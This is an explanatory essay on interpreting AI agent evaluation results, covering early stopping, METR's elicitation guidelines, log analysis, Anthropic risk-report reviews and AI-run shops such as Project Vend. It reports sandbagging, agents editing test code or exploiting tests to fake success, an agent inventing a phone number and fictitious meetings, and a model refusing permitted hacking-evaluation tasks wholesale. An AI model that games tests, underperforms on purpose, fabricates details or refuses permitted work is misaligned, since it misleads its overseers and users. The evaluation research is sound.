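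Some agents adjust their effort to the time limit stated in their instructions. Cole and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to design an electric aircraft, telling it in some runs that it had four hours and in others that it had eight. Nothing else differed between the two groups. The model scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours, even though 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. When told it had four hours, it often stopped after about one, and no run in either group reached its limit. The same change in the stated limit added 7.1 points on a storm-surge forecasting task.

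Other models responded differently. GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time and got the same score on the aircraft whether it had eight hours or sixteen, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all the time they had. A published score may therefore depend on a stated limit the agent never came close to reaching.

The context window can also lead an agent to stop early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it neared what it treated as the limit of its window, which engineers call "context anxiety". Summarising the history was not enough to stop this, but handing the work to a fresh agent was. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not show the behaviour in the same scaffold, so the fresh starts were no longer needed. A failure caused by this habit would therefore have been a poor guide to the next model's performance.

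Forcing an agent to keep working has mixed results. In three selected runs of *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of work on the software that trains and runs AI models, a program prompted the agent to continue after it had declared completion, and scores rose by 7% to 25% within the original budget. But three selected runs can't show how often this works.

*PaperBench* tested the effect of early stopping by removing the option to stop and prompting agents to work step by step. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, perhaps because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Tripling o1's time limit to 36 hours then raised its score only to 26.0%.

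Stopping early is sometimes the right choice. *BAGEN* (2026) describes the opposite fault to stopping too early, in which agents keep predicting success on tasks they are going to fail. Ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The useful skill is therefore telling which runs are worth continuing.

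### Whether effort is part of capability

People disagree about how to describe an agent that quits with most of its budget left but would have succeeded if pushed. One view is that the agent had the ability but did not use it. Redwood Research takes roughly this position in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which treats a capability as an upper limit on the score a model will reach in use, but acknowledges that skills are hard to separate cleanly from propensities. Anyone setting such a limit has to allow for effort that a different prompt might bring out.

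On the other view, persistence and judgement about when to continue are part of the ability. *Agent in a Bottle* calls managing the token budget "itself a capability". Cole and colleagues built their benchmark partly to test whether agents can tell when a job is done, because an agent that can't will always need a person to check.

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer objected to the conditional analysis, which ties ability to succeeding when one tries, by pointing out that some people can't try. A person with a phobia of red sweets would succeed in taking one if they reached for it, but they can't bring themselves to reach, and it seems wrong to say that they can take one. An agent that no prompt will keep working is in a similar position, unlike one that resumes when told it has more time.

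The two views predict different results from a simple change of prompt. If only effort is missing, a short instruction that gives no new information about the task should raise scores substantially. If judgement is missing, the same instruction should make the agent use more of its resources without achieving much, and the agent will need information or someone else's judgement to improve.

Opus 5.5 on the aircraft task supports the first prediction, since having more hours gave it no information about aircraft. Fulcrum's failed attempts support the second, because agents that had to use their labels wasted them. Another experiment by Cole and colleagues, which gave finished runs on two tasks an extra hour, also supports the second. Some agents were told to check every change against their current version and to keep the original unless something proved better. They resubmitted the original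 unchanged in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for agents given a neutral instruction, but scored no better.

The patient-advocacy runs also suggest that lack of effort was not the only cause of failure. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. These agents had mostly stopped because they had not found a working route. But being given the route also spared them much of the work, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have found one with more persistence. Effort mattered somewhat, since turning down the models' reasoning setting cut the two rates to 10.6% and 17.0%.

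Fulcrum's statement that the task was learnable does not fit neatly with either view. It contained nothing about the rubric, so the agent came up with the better instructions itself. But the agent also learned from it that a score of 4 was poor, which it had failed to judge on its own. The researchers could truthfully offer this encouragement because they had designed the task. Nobody can promise an agent that an open problem has a solution within reach, and on a hopeless task the same encouragement might only increase the cost.

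When measuring maximal performance, it seems reasonable to allow any prompt or restart rule that a person could write without knowing the answer, and to report separately any hint about what score is attainable. Measures of typical performance should include the early stops, because a user may not realise that the agent stopped too soon. For example, a secretary who reads that the centre has no rooms free has no reason to tell the agent to look again.

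A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make failures less informative, because the model could do badly on exactly the tasks whose results mattered most, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might not reveal the underperformance. Redwood Research judged that the models of its time were probably incapable of targeted sandbagging, but that judgement is now dated, and it is unclear how common sandbagging is in current models. The early stops on AutoLab and in the poetry task don't show whether the models were sandbagging, since ordinary misjudgement would also explain them.

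## How much a failure should change a belief about capability

A weak scaffold, a small budget, an early stop or a faulty grader can make a capable model fail, so a single failure is usually weaker evidence about ability than a single success.

Successes can mislead too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, took a bug fix from a project's later history, or edited the test code to report success. But an agent needs a shortcut or a lucky guess to succeed without the ability, while many ordinary problems can make a capable agent fail.

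### From one failure to ten

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate this difference. Suppose the choir's secretary initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can book rooms. Half of all setups contain a fault, such as a CAPTCHA the model can't see, that blocks every run. In a working setup, a capable agent succeeds in 80% of runs. An incapable agent never succeeds. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

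Write $K$ for "the model is capable" and $F$ for a failed run. A capable agent always fails if the setup has a fault, and fails in 20% of runs if it doesn't:

$$P(F\mid K)=0.5+0.5\times 0.2=0.6.$$

An incapable agent always fails, so after one failure the secretary's belief should be

$$P(K\mid F)=\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 1}=0.375.$$

One success, by contrast, would have raised the belief from 0.5 to 1. Even if an incapable agent had a 1% chance of appearing to succeed, perhaps because of a lenient grader, a success would still have raised the belief to 0.98.

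The obvious next step is to run the agent again, but this helps less than one might expect.

| What the secretary observes | Probability if the model is capable | Belief that it is capable |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Ten failures in the same setup | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Ten failures in ten independently built setups | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| One failure, after the logs rule out a fault | 0.2 | 0.17 |

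Two failures in the same setup lower the belief that the model is capable to 0.34, and the next eight hardly change it. By then only three explanations are left, all about equally likely: a capable model in a faulty setup, an incapable model in a faulty setup, and an incapable model in a working one. The next run would fail under all three, so more runs can't tell them apart.

Failures in ten independently built setups are far more informative because the setups are unlikely to all be faulty. Reading the logs takes much less work than building ten setups, and one failure in a setup known to work is stronger evidence than ten in a setup that nobody has checked. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If the person reading the logs would notice nine in ten faults and finds none, the belief falls to 0.21.

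Real setups are rarely as independent as the calculation assumes. Ten teams might build ten scaffolds that all turn web pages into plain text, so the model would never see the CAPTCHA. A mistake in the task, or a model that underperforms on purpose, would also affect every setup. If there is a 5% chance that a shared problem like these would make a capable model fail in every setup, ten failures in ten setups leave the belief at about 0.05 instead of 0.006, and a thousand more failures would barely lower it.

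The starting belief also matters. One unexplained failure would move someone who began at 0.9 to 0.84 and someone who began at 0.1 to 0.06, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

How much a failure should change the belief also depends on what "capable" means. If it means succeeding in 10% of runs in a working setup, one failure lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.47. It would take 15 failures to lower it to 0.17, as a single failure did when the success rate was 80%.

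### No successes in n runs

A tester who would rather not choose a starting belief can ask which success rates are compatible with the results. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of no successes in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

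because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 failures and no successes, the success rate is probably below 3%. After ten, the rule gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%.

The bound applies only to the setup the tester used. If the choir's scaffold can't show the model a CAPTCHA, 300 failed runs correctly put the success rate with that scaffold below 1%, but they don't help predict what would happen if the scaffold passed screenshots to the model.

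The same reasoning applies to a single success. At the same level of confidence, one success in one run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so it may show that the agent can do the task, but not how often.

### Sorting failures by whether they can be fixed

In 2024, METR published guidelines for measuring what dangerous abilities a model could have after a plausible amount of further work on it. Someone might steal a model and train it further, and the many users of a released model will try prompts that no tester thought of. A developer might even have adjusted a model to fail the particular tests that evaluators use.

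The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set and a test set. The first step is basic elicitation, which means using a model trained to follow instructions and use tools, in a scaffold that lets it reason, run commands and handle a long history. The evaluator runs this agent on the development tasks, works out why it fails and tries to fix the most important causes. The evaluator stops after dealing with all the easily fixed failures and every other major cause, or at least the top five if new causes keep appearing. The agent then attempts the test tasks, and how the evaluator treats a failure there depends on its class.

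| METR's class | Meaning | Example | What the evaluator does in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to underlying ability, and the same easy fix works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, repairs it and continues, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leaves it as a failure |
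| Trade-off | Easy to fix on this task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or leaves whatever the development work did not cure |

Testing the agent on tasks that were not used to develop a repair shows whether the repair is general. If the agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluator has probably tuned it to the development tasks. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests the opposite problem, that the elicitation is still poor.

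METR's category of spurious failures is wider than incidental failures because it includes the model's bad habits as well as broken software. To identify such a habit, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, and whether the model consistently errs in the same direction. For example, a line in the prompt may be enough to correct a model that always underestimates how much time it has, but a model that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others has a problem with judgement.

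METR's list of spurious failures includes websites that block programs, so an evaluator could solve the CAPTCHA for the choir's agent and let the run continue. The guidelines would also allow the evaluator to count the run as a success, although the agent might have failed later at the payment page. Counting it as a success is reasonable when underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, but it is a poor way to estimate whether the choir will get its room.

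Failures in which an agent stops early are harder to classify. METR classed giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, and abandoning an approach too easily as a trade-off. Fulcrum Research's poetry experiments cast some doubt on the first classification, because agents that had to use nearly all their labels improved little. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the three classes behave as it described.

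Because the sorting depends on judgement, an evaluator could use it to reach a preferred answer. METR therefore treated a significantly lower score after removing or repeating runs as a sign of manipulation. Evaluators should read every test run that fell short of the best score and write down why it did. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team should try to improve them. METR also suggested testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

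METR's recent assessments rely less on sorting individual failures. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper bound on its abilities, but METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at a leading AI company. METR had seen it misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. The model also seemed roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this.

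By September, METR (2026) was relying even more on the developer. It based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR wrote the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

In a progress report, METR (2026) also lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources. Bayes' rule applies to these as well. If a model could do something valuable, there might be a 70% chance that the public would have heard about it by now. Hearing nothing would then lower a belief of 0.5 that the model can do it to 0.23. If the company had kept the model to itself, that chance might be close to zero, and hearing nothing would barely change the belief.

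### What the logs reveal

A log, or transcript, records what the model received, what it wrote and what its tools returned. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its own tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. In about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly every message was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted this as its answer through the submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded these attempts as failures, but the institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never tried.

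Three other models from the same developer seldom refused outright, but after a while they stopped working on the task and instead asked for more information, gave the user instructions or declared the task impossible. On a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, such remarks appeared in 20% to 60% of their messages. These remarks are hard to interpret because a model that has run out of ideas may also call a task impossible. In that case, giving up is a result of inability, not a separate cause of failure. The institute didn't test which of these problems better prompts would have fixed.

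The logs, unlike the scores, also showed that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

Log checks can miss faults. A keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of another model's transcripts, but when the institute had a language model scan messages from 20 tasks for refusals, the scan flagged almost none for that model. One likely reason is that the scan read only commentary, which more than three-quarters of that model's messages lacked.

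Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They ran 13 models and began with tasks that almost no agent solved, especially those on which better models did worse. They then gave a language model the instructions, the log and the expected answer, but not the grade, and had it judge whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked every case by hand.

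The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, agents solved 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts. After the researchers removed the flawed tasks, that average rose to 40.0%.

The rise is largely arithmetic. The change in the average implies that agents passed only about 1.6% of the removed tasks, and removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would roughly double a score. How to interpret the rise therefore depends on whether the removed tasks were faulty or just difficult. The manual check suggests they were faulty, and so does the fact that another team had independently found many of the same errors.

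Repeating a test in many setups doesn't replace reading the logs when the task itself is faulty, because a new scaffold doesn't correct a wrong answer key. In the airline tasks, ten independently built agents would all have failed for the same reason, so the calculation that gave 0.006 would have been badly wrong.

Reading the logs can also lower an estimate of how useful an agent would be. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

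Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make log analysis unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will find more of them. They also consider the objection that a success by an unexpected route is still a success, since outcomes are what count in the real world. They reply that a test has to predict future behaviour, and a success that depends on an accident of the test may not be repeated if the surroundings change slightly.

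The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, because long logs have to be read by a language model whose judgements also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than additional runs. The Bayesian example supports the second claim if the additional runs use the same setup.

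How thoroughly evaluators must read the logs depends on their purpose. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates the main research question, such as whether an agent can solve a coding challenge, from the supporting question of whether the test worked as intended. For the supporting question, one clear example of a CAPTCHA or a wrong answer key can be enough to discard a result. To estimate how much of a low score such faults explain, evaluators need to know how often the faults occur in both successful and failed runs, and how often the person or model reading the logs makes mistakes.

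### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Benchmark designers who find a fault in a task usually have to release a corrected version and retest older models. In an open-world evaluation, people can fix a fault before or even during the run that counts. Kapoor and colleagues did this in the first experiment of their CRUX project, in which an agent had to publish a simple iPhone app.

They chose the task mainly for the steps after programming. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and pass its review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had control of a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts.

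The team first did two dry runs that didn't involve Apple's submission process, and fixed the scaffold bugs that these runs exposed. Any of these bugs could otherwise have ended the real attempt and led readers to conclude that the agent couldn't publish an app.

The researchers also decided in advance to let the agent hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They told it so because they worried that it might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should, since they had also told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests. Telling a model about a test can change its behaviour, but they argue that this matters little when measuring capability, because an agent that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test. That argument applies only to successes, because if the agent had failed, its knowledge of the test would have been another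 possible cause.

In the counted run, the agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, and the team recorded why. Four were because of Apple's requirements or flaws in the setup. People had to handle a security prompt that Apple deliberately blocks programs from controlling, log in to the developer account, restart the scaffold after a crash, and tell the agent to seek approval before publishing.

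The fifth intervention was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details the team had already given it. The record of this intervention is more useful than the count alone. When the agent got stuck and asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the earlier login details. The agent searched its memory briefly but didn't try to sign in, and then solved the problem itself by finding an access key that was still on the machine.

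The agent also made an error that was visible in the logs but not in the outcome. Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking for a real one. The team didn't notice until a later round of review. The published app has a sound switch that doesn't work, and one screenshot in its listing is badly formatted. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could answer any.

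The cost should be broken down in a similar way. Most of the roughly $1,000 was spent checking for Apple's decision, partly because the team had set the scaffold to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the usual thirty. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Someone who wanted to flood the App Store with apps would care about the $25 spent on development and submission, and could easily reduce the rest. The team therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

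If the researchers had allowed no help, the same agent would probably have failed at Apple's security prompt. A headline about that failure would have been accurate but would have falsely reassured Apple, since a spammer could deal with the prompt by hand.

### When help begins to supply the ability

Help can also make a success less informative. In the Bayesian example, a success was nearly conclusive because an incapable agent almost never succeeded. Suppose people help so much that an incapable agent would succeed in 40% of runs and a capable one in 80%. A success then raises the probability that the agent is capable from 0.5 to only 0.67.

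Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that exploited the test instead of doing what the researchers wanted. In a second version with human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step computations it had never seen in training. These results are good evidence that the agent could do the work under direction, but much weaker evidence that it could have chosen the direction itself.

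One practical test is whether someone who couldn't do the task could have given the agent the same help. Anyone can solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed program without knowing how to build an app, but telling an agent that its whole approach is wrong usually takes someone who understands the problem. This test is close to METR's test for spurious failures and has a similar weakness. Anyone could have reminded the CRUX agent where its login details were, yet METR lists difficulty using earlier information as a real failure.

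It also matters who notices that something is wrong. Someone who watches the run and steps in at the right moment supplies some of the judgement, even if they only say "check that again", while someone who only answers the agent's requests leaves the agent to notice its own errors. The choir's secretary could reasonably solve a puzzle when the agent asks. If the secretary also has to catch every wrong date, the agent can fill in forms but can't yet be trusted to book rooms.

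Repeating the run with less help would settle many of these cases, but it often costs too much. A written record of each intervention is a cheaper substitute, because it lets readers with a different standard for acceptable help reclassify the result themselves.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

In a safety assessment, a developer might argue that a model is safe to use because it can't carry out a particular kind of harm, and failures may be the main evidence for this. Being wrong can have very serious consequences. Suppose that wrongly treating a capable model as incapable would be 100 times worse than the opposite error. It then makes sense to treat the model as incapable only if the probability that it is capable is below about 1%. One failure in a checked setup, which left the secretary's estimate at 0.17, is not nearly enough. Ten failures in ten independent setups would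 be enough, but not if there were a 5% chance that all ten shared a hidden problem.

Even that standard assumes that a capable agent succeeds most of the time. A success rate of 1% could be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, but ten failures in ten independent setups would lower a belief of 0.5 that the agent has that capability only to 0.49. A claim of inability must therefore state what success rate would matter, and in whose hands. The tests should allow at least the budget, tools and further training that such a user could obtain. Testers also need evidence that the model was trying, and some margin for improvements that people will find after the test.

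One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could cause a catastrophe. The assessment depends partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists several ways this claim could be wrong. The abilities might be stronger than it believes, they might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

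METR published an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

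That last doubt matters because a result is weak evidence if the test would probably have produced it either way. If a method would find low risk nine times out of ten even when the risk was high, a finding of low risk would lower the probability of high risk only from 0.5 to 0.47. So reviewers can accept a conclusion because of everything else they know about the models, while giving little weight to the argument offered for it.

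Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

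METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it.

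On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That kind of evidence takes time to accumulate, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model. It is also weakest for models that only the company's own staff use.

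An argument from inability also has to be made again for each stronger model. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had much greater access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way, and outsiders can't check which interpretation is right.

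## AI-run shops, companies and other public experiments

Few public demonstrations are repeated when a better model comes out, but AI-run businesses have been. A series of these experiments began in 2025 with an agent that ran a shop badly in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that experiment, has since put agents in charge of more vending machines, a café and a group of small online companies. The conditions changed along with the models, but the series still gives some idea of which failures went away.

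### A small refrigerator in San Francisco

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to customers, who were Anthropic employees. It had tools for web search, email and keeping notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, but the agent wasn't told this. The agent's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

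The agent did some of the work adequately. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service at an employee's suggestion, and refused requests for harmful items. It was much worse at pricing. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

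It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them noted that almost all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it resumed offering them within days.

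Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely came from weak scaffolding. It proposed stronger prompts, better search tools, a customer database and regular reflection on the shop's results. It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

This diagnosis fits some of the mistakes better than others. An agent that can't easily see what it paid for an item may well sell it at a loss. The discounts resemble what METR calls a spurious failure, because the agent consistently erred towards generosity and an attentive person with no retail experience could have corrected it. The Coke Zero mistake is harder to blame on missing tools, since the customer had told the agent the relevant fact. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so the shop probably lost more money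 than it would have in an ordinary office.

On 31 March 2025 the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and then claimed to have signed a contract in person. The next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. It stopped after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. The agent had been told some false things about its setup, such as that it was using email when it was using Slack, but Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

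### New models and new tools at the same time

Anthropic's follow-up that December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a business that was doing much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model, and the agent now ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It now rarely lost money over a week, but it still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

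| Failure in the first phase | What changed | Result in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The inventory system showed what the agent had paid | Most prices left a profit, with exceptions such as some hats |
| Quoting prices and delivery times without checking | The prompt required research first, and the agent had a web browser | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
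| Giving discounts on request | A second agent had to approve them, the prompts were firmer and customers pushed less | About 80% fewer discounts, but more refunds and store credits |
| Believing what customers said | No specific defence | The failure continued |

Anthropic says the required checks were among the most effective changes. The agent also got a customer database, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. A separate agent took over the design and sale of T-shirts and other merchandise, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks adding the second agent helped because the two had clearly separate jobs.

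A third agent, the "CEO", helped much less. It set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently, approving about eight times as many as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. The CEO and the shopkeeper sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until firmer prompts stopped this. Since the CEO used the same model as the shopkeeper, it had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of the CEO.

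It is difficult to say how much of the recovery came from the new models. Write $Y(m,h)$ for the shop's profit with model $m$ and scaffold $h$, where 1 is the old version and 2 the new one. The improvement can then be divided into two parts:

$$Y(m_2,h_2)-Y(m_1,h_1)=\underbrace{Y(m_2,h_1)-Y(m_1,h_1)}_{\text{new model}}+\underbrace{Y(m_2,h_2)-Y(m_2,h_1)}_{\text{new scaffold}}.$$

Anthropic observed only the two quantities on the left. To separate the parts, it would also have needed $Y(m_2,h_1)$, the profit of a newer model in the original shop. Even this would not have been enough, because the customers, who were employees, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have raised profits with any model and any tools. The phases were also not clearly separated, since Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the setup throughout.

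Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both the first-phase and second-phase setups, which is close to the comparison that the office shop lacked. But in its short account, Anthropic reports only that the reporters found creative ways to get free items, without separate results for the two setups. The trial therefore shows that people outside Anthropic could exploit the agent too, but not how much the changes had helped.

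The remaining failures mostly involved trusting people. The agent believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent. It then confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. When another employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

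In a third case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. This is weaker evidence of a problem with the model, because many human shopkeepers would not have known about the law either. Showing the agent its costs does not prevent this kind of mistake, and Anthropic again suspects that training the model to be helpful was a cause.

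### The same business with different models

A simulation makes it easier to test the model in isolation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The agent manages stock and prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. Its score is its final account balance, averaged over five runs.

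In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had finished with $9,619. Both ran the same simulated business, so most of this 61% difference probably comes from the model. But a newer model isn't always clearly better. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and the older Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, a difference much smaller than the margin of error for either.

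These scores suggest that newer models are better at running a shop, but they can't supply the information missing from Project Vend, which used earlier models. Anthropic also cautioned that simulations have limits, and it set up the real shop partly to encounter situations nobody would have thought to simulate.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson considered the real vending machine more or less a solved problem. Fortune (2026) quotes Petersson as saying that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year people probably couldn't do much better. Petersson has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because Andon Labs' business is building autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", according to Y Combinator's recruitment page *Andon Labs*. Petersson also advised every major company to build a shadow copy of itself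 to find out how close replacement is.

The claim may still be true, partly because an office vending machine has a fixed location, limited shelf space and customers who are already in the building. Once an agent stops selling at a loss and keeps popular items in stock, even an excellent manager might not do much better. Having a person run a similar machine with the same customers and budget would test this.

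The comparison would also have to cover only the part of the job that the agent does. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents made all the business decisions, but Andon Labs' staff could help with ordering and did physical work such as restocking, for a fee. A person running such a machine could also do this work, so the agent might match that person's decisions and still cost more overall.

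### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs later leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on the first two weeks in May. Distill Intelligence, which tracks company news, puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor. It also reports that the agent closed deals with other businesses and hosted events, one of which lost money in return for publicity.

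The café has to pay for rent, staff and ingredients, so sales alone don't show whether it succeeded. Some customers probably visit because they are curious about a café run by an AI, and fewer would come if such cafés were common. The event that lost money could have been a sensible investment or a bad deal that the agent justified afterwards. Later sales would help show which it was, if the event's effect on them could be separated from that of the general publicity.

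The café involves a wider range of work than the refrigerator did. According to Fortune, Petersson said that agents running real businesses now hire staff, manage supply chains and pass government labour inspections with no human decision-maker. If so, the agents have improved since one offered an employee an illegal wage in 2025. But an inspection checks whether a business follows labour rules, not whether it is well run, and Petersson has the same interest here as he did with the vending machine.

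### Agents without customers

The vending machines and the café could sell to people passing by. Bottleneck Labs, which publishes tests of agents that run businesses with real money, gave its agents no passing customers, and they sold nothing.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the first trial, in July 2026. The agent had 24 hours to grow a business, an existing iPhone app with 61 users, as much as possible. It was given unlimited tokens, a Mac with administrator access and $350. It made several legitimate improvements to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new customers. It ended with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. The reported loss of $447 exceeds the original $350, so it must include other costs, presumably for running the model.

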